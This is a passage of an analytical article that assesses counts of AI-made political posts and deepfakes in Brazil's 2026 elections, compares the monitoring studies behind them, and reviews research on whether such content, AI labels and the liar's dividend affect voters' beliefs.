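The platform shares in the last row are a reason for caution in comparing the other rows. Instagram supplied half of the Observatório's posts, TikTok 21% and X 16%, while Facebook was a minor source. In VigIA's first batch, which began where the Observatório stopped, Facebook supplied nearly three-quarters. AI-made political posts can't have shifted from Instagram to Facebook that suddenly, so the shares mostly reflect where each team searched.

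Lula appeared almost exactly twice as often as Flávio Bolsonaro in both counts, though, despite the different teams, months and platforms. Balduino describes the 112 posts showing Lula as pejorative, while Bahia Notícias describes them only as artificial reproductions of his image or voice. If Balduino is right, the match is partly luck. The shares of posts without a label are also close, but that agreement is weaker evidence because labelled posts are easier for any team to find, which may have lowered both figures.

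### Why the shares of satire and deepfakes differ

The Observatório classed 250 of its 413 posts as satire or humour and the other 163 as disinformation. VigIA sorted its posts into promotion, attack and humour. A harmless AI picture praising a candidate would clearly fit under promotion in VigIA's scheme. The Observatório had no such class and may well have counted such pictures as humour.

The Observatório also sorted its posts by attitude. It classed 64% as criticising or attacking someone and 34% as praising or endorsing a politician or cause, while six posts used politicians' images in online scams. Of its 413 posts, about 264 were attacks and 250 were satirical, so at least 101 must have been both. VigIA seems to have given each post a single main purpose. If the Observatório had done the same and counted its satirical attacks only as attacks, its satire share would have fallen from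 60% to 36% or less, much closer to the quarter VigIA found.

A large part of the gap could come from how the counts categorise posts. Some of it probably reflects a real difference in the posts, since candidates can't openly ask for votes before official campaigning starts and have more use for AI-made adverts afterwards. Praise made up 34% of the posts in the Observatório's count, and promotion made up 45% of those in VigIA's.

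The Observatório's wider definition probably explains much of the difference in deepfakes, since it doesn't require false words or actions.

The posts from politicians and parties support this explanation. Of the Observatório's posts, 92 came from politicians, 53 from parties and 268 from everyone else. About 335 of the posts were deepfakes, so even if all 268 from everyone else were deepfakes, at least 67 of the 145 from politicians and parties were too, or 46%. In VigIA's September figures, deepfakes were only 13% of the AI-made posts from official accounts. Politicians may have become more careful once the campaign began, but a change that large is hard to believe. A wider definition of deepfake in the Observatório's count would easily explain the difference, because it would include politicians' flattering AI pictures of themselves.

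The choice of posts could also have pushed the share up. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) described the Observatório's work on the 2024 elections as a search for possible breaches of the TSE's rules, and Data Privacy Brasil (2026) described it as mapping AI in political content with a potential impact. Both aims give reason to record a deepfake, even a labelled one, but little reason to record a labelled poster with an AI-drawn sunrise.

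### Flávio Bolsonaro's party and the others

Flávio Bolsonaro published 13 of the posts in the Observatório's count, more than any other politician, and Mário Frias, a federal deputy from his party, came second with 10. Among the parties, the PL published 28, Lula's PT four and the centre-right PSDB two.

Press accounts disagree about which posts these numbers include. Bahia Notícias presents them as all AI-made posts, while Balduino presents them as only the improper ones, meaning disinformation or posts without a label. Balduino's version fits the totals better. The Observatório attributed 53 posts to parties. Four more parties had at least one post each, and if none of them had more than the third-placed PSDB, all seven had at most 42 posts between them, so the ranking probably leaves some out.

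The PL's lead over the PT is wide enough that it would probably remain even if the monitoring was somewhat uneven. But Democracia em Xeque, which counted labelled and unlabelled material together, had put both parties at the top, so the PL may lead more in improper use of AI than in its use generally. The figures for individuals are too small to conclude much from, since 13 posts in seven and a half months is fewer than two a month.

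### The 2024 municipal elections

Brazil's previous elections, for mayors and councillors in October 2024, are the obvious baseline. The Observatório monitored those too, from 16 August to 6 October, by searching platforms, news outlets and fact-checkers' work. It concluded that AI had not been used on the massive scale expected, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *AI in the 2024 Brazilian elections*. Campaigns with little money used AI for jingles and other material, members of the public made deepfakes that had relatively little impact, and some people made fake nude images of women candidates.

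*Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras* (Santano, 2025) describes a search of TikTok that also turned up little. Election observers from Transparência Eleitoral Brasil followed 975 accounts, searched for terms such as "deepfakes" and worked with the Observatório. After nearly eight weeks, they had 20 videos that they suspected of using AI. A Getulio Vargas Foundation study, cited in The Brazilian Report's *Once a trailblazer in electoral AI rules, Brazil is now falling behind*, found that most of the AI-made content that gained traction in 2024 was satirical and easy to recognise.

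A count from the same year had very different results. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online disinformation, found 78 confirmed or alleged political deepfakes between 1 May and 27 October 2024. Only eight were satirical, and 27 accused a candidate of a crime or other misconduct, according to DFRLab's *Brazil’s electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections*. Its author, Beatriz Farrugia, was later responsible for VigIA's report.

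Farrugia wrote in 2024 that no reliable and efficient method existed for collecting synthetic content systematically, so she searched for people talking about deepfakes, using the Portuguese words for "deepfake" and "artificial intelligence". People mostly use those words about a political video when they are complaining, and somebody had reported 49 of the 78 cases to the authorities. Such a count would rarely include a joke that amused everyone. The Getulio Vargas Foundation study covered content that gained traction, and jokes spread easily. Both findings can be right, because the AI-made content that spread in 2024 was mostly satire, while the content that led to complaints mostly was not.

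Searching for complaints also brings in material that may not be AI-made. In Fortaleza, a candidate for mayor dismissed a damaging recording as a deepfake of his voice, and experts and detection tools could not determine whether it was. The DFRLab count therefore includes alleged cases, whereas VigIA counted only posts that its reviewers judged to be AI-made.

VigIA's 2,563 posts are about thirty-three times DFRLab's 78 cases from two years earlier, a ratio that is almost meaningless as a measure of growth because the elections were of different kinds and the searches had little in common. DFRLab also seems to have recorded each clip once and noted that it had spread, while VigIA counted posts.

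### What rose by 308%

Lupa's own figures for 2024 and 2025 are a better guide to the trend, because one organisation did the counting in both years. In 2024 Lupa found AI-made content in 39 of its fact-checks, or 4.6% of the total, Agência Brasil reported. In 2025 the number was 159, or 25%. The 308% increase in AI-made fakes is the rise in the number of these fact-checks.

These percentages imply about 850 checks in 2024 and 640 in 2025, so Lupa found four times as many AI-made items while doing fewer checks. But the figures count fact-checks, and one check might concern a video that 500 people saw or one that five million saw. Agência Brasil's statement that the dissemination of AI-made fakes had more than tripled therefore goes beyond what the figures measure. Editors may also have become more interested in AI, though this probably doesn't explain the whole rise from about one check in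 22 to one in four.

Political AI-made content grew faster than AI-made content overall. In 2024, AI appeared mainly in scams, such as deepfakes of celebrities advertising fraudulent websites, and a third of the AI-made content had an ideological slant. In 2025, almost 45% did. That works out to roughly 13 political cases in 2024 and 70 in 2025, even though only 2024 was an election year.

### Was the election "flooded"?

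The Rio Times wrote in November that AI fakes had "flooded" the election. Caniato had already used *enxurrada* (torrent) on 1 October, when the count stood at 920. The use of the same metaphor for both totals suggests that it doesn't depend much on the number.

VigIA's study doesn't give a total for political posts published in Brazil, so we can't tell whether 2,563 is a large share of them. The count averages about 33 posts a day over 77 days, in a country with some 155 million voters. In an invented example, if 20,000 candidates each posted once a day during the 50 days before the first round, they would publish a million posts. VigIA's confirmed posts would equal about a quarter of 1% of that, and including voters' posts in the total would make the share smaller.

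The headline could still be true, because VigIA's count is only a minimum. But "flooded" describes how much of the campaign was AI-made, and a minimum count can't support that claim without the total number of posts. Even an accurate share of posts could mislead about how much AI-made content people saw, because one popular video can reach more people than thousands of obscure ones.

The Jornal de Brasília headline *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026) claimed only that deepfakes dominated the posts made with AI, which was true of VigIA's material at the time.

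The evidence that AI-made political posts increased is much stronger than the evidence that they flooded the election. AI accounted for a far larger share of Lupa's checks in 2025 than in 2024. The Observatório found only scattered uses during the 2024 campaign, but recorded 413 posts in 2026 before official campaigning had begun. Each comparison has weaknesses, but together they make it very likely that AI-made political posts were much more common in 2026 than two years earlier.

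### What a random sample would add

A random sample would give the missing figure, the share of posts made with AI. Researchers would start with a list of public accounts, such as the 815 official profiles that DFRLab followed in 2024, collect all their posts, and pick some at random, whether or not they looked suspicious. If 60 of 2,000 sampled posts were AI-made, the estimated share would be 3%, with a margin of error of about 0.75 percentage points. In a million posts, that would mean roughly 22,500 to 37,500 made with AI.

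To estimate what voters saw, the researchers would sample posts in proportion to their views. A post with a million views would be a thousand times as likely to enter the sample as one with a thousand, and the result would be the share of views that went to AI-made posts.

VigIA could have analysed a random sample of about 2,700 posts, since it analysed roughly that many for its final count. But if 3% of posts were made with AI, the sample would have included only about 81 of them, too few for reliable figures on labels, purposes and publishers. A project would therefore need both a random sample and a search for suspicious posts.

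Reviewers would also have to be stricter with a random sample. Nearly all the posts in it would be genuine, so mislabeling even a small share of them as AI-made would inflate the result.

Collecting the posts is harder than drawing the sample. Researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram with CrowdTangle, a free tool that Meta shut down in August 2024. They must now apply to Meta for access to its replacement, and Santano says applying is a particular burden for smaller organisations.

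### Private messages

Of the 78 cases in DFRLab's search, 25 came from WhatsApp, the largest source, and 17 were audio clips. In Lupa's figures on misinformation, WhatsApp's share fell from almost 90% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, which Lupa attributed to falsehoods spreading across more platforms. Almost all of VigIA's first batch came from Facebook and Instagram, so the count has probably missed much of what circulated on WhatsApp.

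Because WhatsApp messages are encrypted, nobody, including the company, has a readable collection of them to sample. DFRLab instead monitored 290 public groups devoted to politics. Those groups show what political enthusiasts share with strangers, which may be quite different from what people forward to their families.

The best substitute would be to recruit voters at random and ask them to share the political clips they receive. Many would reasonably refuse, since the other people in their chats never agreed to take part. The voters who forward the most deepfakes might be the least willing to sign up.

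## Whether such posts change what voters believe or do

Before an AI-made post can change a vote, someone usually has to see it, believe it, change an opinion because of it and then act on that opinion at the polls. A count of posts measures none of these steps, and most of the audience drops out along the way. (Ridicule can skip a step, since a joke may make a candidate look weak even to people who know it is fake.)

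In an example with invented rates, 5 million voters see a deepfake attacking Lula and 40% of them, or 2 million, believe it. If 5% of those believers then think worse of him, and a quarter of that group switches to his opponent, the deepfake changes only 25,000 votes. Flávio Bolsonaro lost by nearly 4.4 million votes, so he needed about 2.2 million Lula voters to switch. Even if everyone who saw the deepfake had believed it, only 62,500 would have switched.

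### How many people saw AI-made posts

The highest published view counts are in the millions. Bortolon reported that TikTok videos in which AI-made voters declare their choice for president had 7.4 million views by 24 August, about a week into official campaigning. Campopiano's picture of an invented street cleaner had 2 million views on X, according to Panamerican Dispatch. Dona Maria had 730,000 followers on Instagram by April, 261,100 on TikTok and 28,000 on YouTube.

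The people in these posts are invented, so the posts aren't deepfakes under VigIA's definition. The best-documented audience figures are therefore mostly for synthetic content other than deepfakes. The figures for deepfakes are vaguer. Verificado reports "millions" of views for fake endorsements but doesn't give a count for each clip.

If each of the 7.4 million TikTok views had come from a different voter, the videos would have reached just under 5% of the electorate. The real share on TikTok was lower, because some people watched several of the videos and some viewers were too young to vote. But anyone could also download a video and forward it on WhatsApp, which has no public view counter.

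No published figures show how unevenly views were spread across VigIA's posts, but individual posts can differ widely. Lindbergh Farias's football video had 30,600 views when the Liberal Party complained about it, and Campopiano's picture had about 65 times as many. In a hypothetical case where ten of the 2,563 posts had 2 million views each and the rest averaged 5,000, those ten would account for about 60% of all views.

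Brazilian pollsters asked about AI several times in 2026, but mostly about whether people approved of it:

- In a CNT/MDA poll, 49.8% wanted no AI-made candidate videos or adverts at all, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Metade dos brasileiros defende proibição de propaganda eleitoral feita com IA* (2026).
- Only 21% favoured the use of AI in the campaign, according to a Quaest poll in O Dia's *Maioria dos eleitores rejeita uso de IA em campanhas, aponta Quaest* (2026).
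- An Indexa poll found that 92% rejected deepfakes against opponents, and that voters aged 25 to 44 and those with a degree were more confident of spotting manipulated content, as reported by Fonseca (2026), in *92% dos eleitores rejeitam uso de deepfake contra adversários políticos*.
- More than 58% thought AI would influence votes, according to Schelp (2026), in *Mais de 58% dos brasileiros acreditam que IA vai influenciar voto*.

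The 58% figure is not evidence of influence. People generally expect the media to sway others more than themselves, so many voters could be worried mainly about other people. Voters who are confident they can spot fakes may not be good at it. No Brazilian poll seems to have shown voters deepfakes from the campaign and asked whether they had seen and believed them.

### Can people tell, and does video fool them more than text?

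The best experiments on this question were done outside Brazil. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 2,215 participants tried to tell real political speeches from fabricated ones. People did better when they could see and hear the speaker than when they read a transcript. They relied more on how the words were spoken than on the words themselves.

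This means a deepfake gives viewers more chances to notice a mistake than a false quotation does, as long as it contains mistakes to notice. In the same experiments, people found deepfakes harder to spot when the best speech software of the time produced the voices than when a voice actor recorded them. Voice cloning has improved a great deal since, so people in 2026 were probably worse at spotting good fakes.

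Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested belief more directly in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*. They put invented scandals about the US senator Elizabeth Warren into a news feed and showed it to a nationally representative sample of 5,750 Americans. Some saw a scandal as a deepfake, while others got it as text or audio. More than 40% of those who saw the deepfake believed the scandal had happened, about the same share as among those who got the text or audio.

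Both the deepfake and a written falsehood that was much cheaper to make led people to believe the claim. If this holds in Brazil, a campaign that replaced its false captions with deepfakes would make each viewer only slightly more likely to believe them. It might still reach more viewers, because people may be more willing to watch and share a video than a paragraph. The experiment couldn't measure that because all participants were shown the item they were assigned.

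In a second part of the study, participants tried to sort real videos from deepfakes. Party loyalty had little effect on how well they recognised the deepfakes, but a large effect on how well they recognised the real videos. They were more likely to call a real video fake when it was embarrassing for their own side.

### From belief to a vote

In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) tested 72 persuasive clips on 7,609 Americans. For each message, participants saw the video, read a detailed transcript or saw neither. Video made people more likely to believe that the event had taken place, but its advantage over text in changing attitudes and intended behaviour was much smaller. The clips weren't deepfakes, so the experiment isolates the effect of video as a format.

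Votes are even harder to change. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 US field experiments on campaign contact such as canvassing, phone calls and adverts. Its best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Campaigns had more effect in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't just follow their party.

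AI doesn't seem to have made political persuasion much more effective, at least not through secrecy alone. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports the result of a field experiment. Because the experiment tested covert persuasion over two months, it is weak evidence about a single spectacular deepfake, such as a fake confession on the eve of a vote. It is better evidence against the idea that a steady stream of AI-made political material must shift opinion.

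None of these experiments took place in Brazil, where voters have weaker ties to parties than Americans do. This difference probably matters less for the presidential runoff, since most voters had known Lula's name for decades and Flávio Bolsonaro's surname for years. It could matter more for the thousands of candidates for Congress and the state assemblies. A fake endorsement from a famous singer may be all a voter knows about one of them, and a few thousand votes can decide a seat.

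### What an AI label does to belief

Labelling posts as AI-made lowers belief in true posts as well as false ones. In two experiments with 4,976 participants in the US and the UK, Altay and Gilardi (2024, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*) found that an AI label made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headline was true or false and whether AI or a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

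Participants assumed that AI had written labelled headlines entirely on its own and that nobody had checked them. A candidate who labels a true video about a new hospital because AI drew the background may therefore lose some credibility, while an opponent who leaves the label off loses none unless somebody notices.

Other experiments had found no significant effect on credibility, possibly because most of them recruited volunteers from online panels, who may react differently from the public. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) instead used a random sample of British adults. Half saw an article labelled as AI-generated, and half saw the same article without the label. The label again reduced perceived accuracy, but it had little other effect and didn't change support for the policy that the article described.

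Both experiments used text, and a warning may do even less to undo the impression left by a video. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments, each with at most a few hundred people. Many participants still relied on what they had seen in a deepfake after being warned that it was fake, including some who believed the warning.

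The lack of an AI label on 57% of VigIA's posts therefore matters, but probably less than readers might assume from that figure. Labelling them all would have made viewers slightly more sceptical of the fake newscasts, but also of harmless campaign pictures, by about the same amount. A notice stating that the presenter never said these words would probably have had more effect than one stating that AI made the video.

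### Dismissing a genuine recording as AI-made

Deepfakes may also help politicians who never make one. A politician caught on tape can claim the tape is fake, and the claim sounds more plausible the more fakes people think there are. Law professors Chesney and Citron called this the liar's dividend in 2019.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a problem of inference. Some cameras and editing programs can attach a digital signature that shows where a file came from. Let *p* be the share of political recordings that are fake and *c* the share of genuine recordings that are signed. If no fakes are signed, the chance that an unsigned recording is fake is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

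If 5% of recordings are fake and none are signed, the chance that an unsigned recording is fake is 5%. If 80% of genuine recordings are signed and no fakes are, that chance rises to about 21%, because most genuine recordings are no longer among the unsigned ones. Signatures protect the recordings that have them but make other genuine recordings easier to deny. This especially affects leaks, since a secret recording of a politician made on an old phone will rarely be signed.

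When a politician dismisses real evidence as an AI fake, the excuse depends on how common voters think fakes are, and voters may greatly overestimate this. A headline about an election "flooded" with AI fakes could therefore add to this "liar's dividend", however small AI's real share of the campaign was.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling true stories misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politician. The false claim raised support for the politician among voters of different parties, and worked better than an apology or silence. It was effective against written reports but largely ineffective against video.

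The reassuring result for video may be out of date. The team ran its experiments between 2020 and 2022, when few people had seen a convincing deepfake of a politician. Voters who have since watched hundreds of AI-made clips might accept the excuse for video too, though nobody seems to have shown that they do.

Comments on social media are harder to interpret than survey answers. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, sorted comments on tweets by whether they expressed trust or distrust. People reacted to the story in a tweet as well as to its footage, so the researchers used one label for distrust of either. A commenter who accepted a recording as genuine but doubted the story around it would count the same as one who thought the recording was fake.

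Brazil had a related dispute between the two rounds in 2026. The news magazine Veja published audio attributed to Daniel Vorcaro, the former owner of Banco Master, in which he reportedly describes paying 30 million reais in cash towards Oliver Stone's documentary about Lula, as well as money for the Instituto Lula. The Federal Police and the prosecutor general's office contested Veja's account, according to Alves (2026), in *Polícia Federal avalia periciar áudios de Vorcaro divulgados pela Veja*.

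On 9 October two lawyers asked the police to examine the audio urgently. Bahia Notícias' *PF deve investigar se áudio de Vorcaro sobre Lula é falso* attributes the request to lawyers for Lula's campaign. Police sources told Alves's outlet that an examination could look for cuts, splices and AI manipulation.

Vorcaro's lawyer, Daniel Bialski, said he did not know the recording, according to Brasil de Fato's *Defesa de Vorcaro desconhece áudio; PF e PGR desmentem relato da Veja* (2026). On the same day he told Veja that the voice was Vorcaro's, according to Bonin's *Defesa de Daniel Vorcaro confirma que áudio sobre Lula é do banqueiro* (2026). Both statements can be true, since a lawyer can recognise a client's voice on a recording he has never heard before. By the next day there was also a legal action demanding a right of reply, according to O Dia's *PF desmente Veja e Padilha aciona Justiça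 sobre fake news contra Lula* (2026).

On 17 October VEJA announced in *Os detalhes da perícia que comprova a autenticidade do áudio de Vorcaro* (2026) that a forensic examination had proved the audio authentic. The TSE refused the Lula campaign's request to take the report down, according to VEJA (2026). VEJA was a party to the dispute, so its account of the examination needs some caution. Even a genuine recording would show only that Vorcaro made the accusations, not that they are true.

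Lula's side asked for a test rather than declaring the audio fake, and it had grounds for suspicion, so this isn't a clear case of the liar's dividend. In mid-September, a recording of the presidential candidate Renan Santos talking to the same banker, Vorcaro, had turned out to be AI-made. Those who shared it falsely presented it as a leak published by The Intercept Brasil, according to Projeto Comprova's *Áudio de Renan Santos a Daniel Vorcaro foi criado por IA* (2026).

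Still, eight days of a three-week runoff campaign passed between the request for an examination and Veja's announcement. A fake from September had made it reasonable to doubt a different recording in October, and a politician can benefit from such a delay without lying. Such doubts may never be resolved. In the 2024 Fortaleza case, experts could not determine whether a candidate's voice was real.

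### Less trust, or an audience already convinced?

Repeated fakes may wear down trust even when few people believe any of them. The best support comes from an experiment in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020), in which 2,005 people in the UK watched versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Only about 15% were deceived. More than a third of those who saw a deceptive version were unsure whether Obama had said it, compared with just over a quarter of those who saw the full video, which explains the trick. The people left unsure also trusted news on social media less.

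Warnings can have a similar effect. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found in *Negative consequences of informing voters about deepfakes* that telling people about deepfakes didn't help them spot any, but made them more likely to think that the videos they watched were fake, including the real ones. Fact-checkers and courts that warn about AI in general terms may therefore cause some of the harm they are trying to prevent. Pointing to a particular clip and explaining what is wrong with it seems safer.

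The evidence for the long-term part of the argument is much weaker. These experiments measured reactions to one clip or one warning, usually within minutes, and nobody has followed voters through a campaign to see whether doubt builds up. In the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, false claims of misinformation did not reduce general trust in the media. Some loss of trust in social media posts might be healthy if people still believe reliable sources.

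*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* takes the opposite view, that most political fakes reach people who have already made up their minds. It cites Allcott and Gentzkow's 2017 work on false news in the 2016 US election. In that account, exposure was highest among people already persuaded, and the fabricated stories changed few minds. Voters do most harm to themselves when they use the existence of fakes as a reason to disbelieve genuine evidence.

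The small effects of video and of campaigning in general fit this view well. It is less certain that the Brazilian audience was as one-sided as the American one. Someone who follows Dona Maria on Instagram has probably chosen to hear complaints about Lula, but a member of a family WhatsApp group gets whatever relatives forward. Nobody has published the political leanings of the people who saw VigIA's posts.

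Even when its audience already agrees with it, a deepfake might persuade lukewarm supporters to vote, donate or share the next clip. Experiments that measure only candidate preference would not detect these effects. Voting is compulsory for most Brazilian adults, so there is less room to raise turnout than in the United States, though millions still abstain.

The evidence suggests that AI-made posts changed few votes in the presidential election. Lula won even though he was the main target of the attacks in VigIA's September figures. His win alone proves little, since he might have won by more without the attacks, but an effect of millions of votes would be far larger than the experiments indicate. Damage to trust is more plausible for recordings like Vorcaro's, where voters had a few days to decide whether to believe a voice and could not check it themselves.
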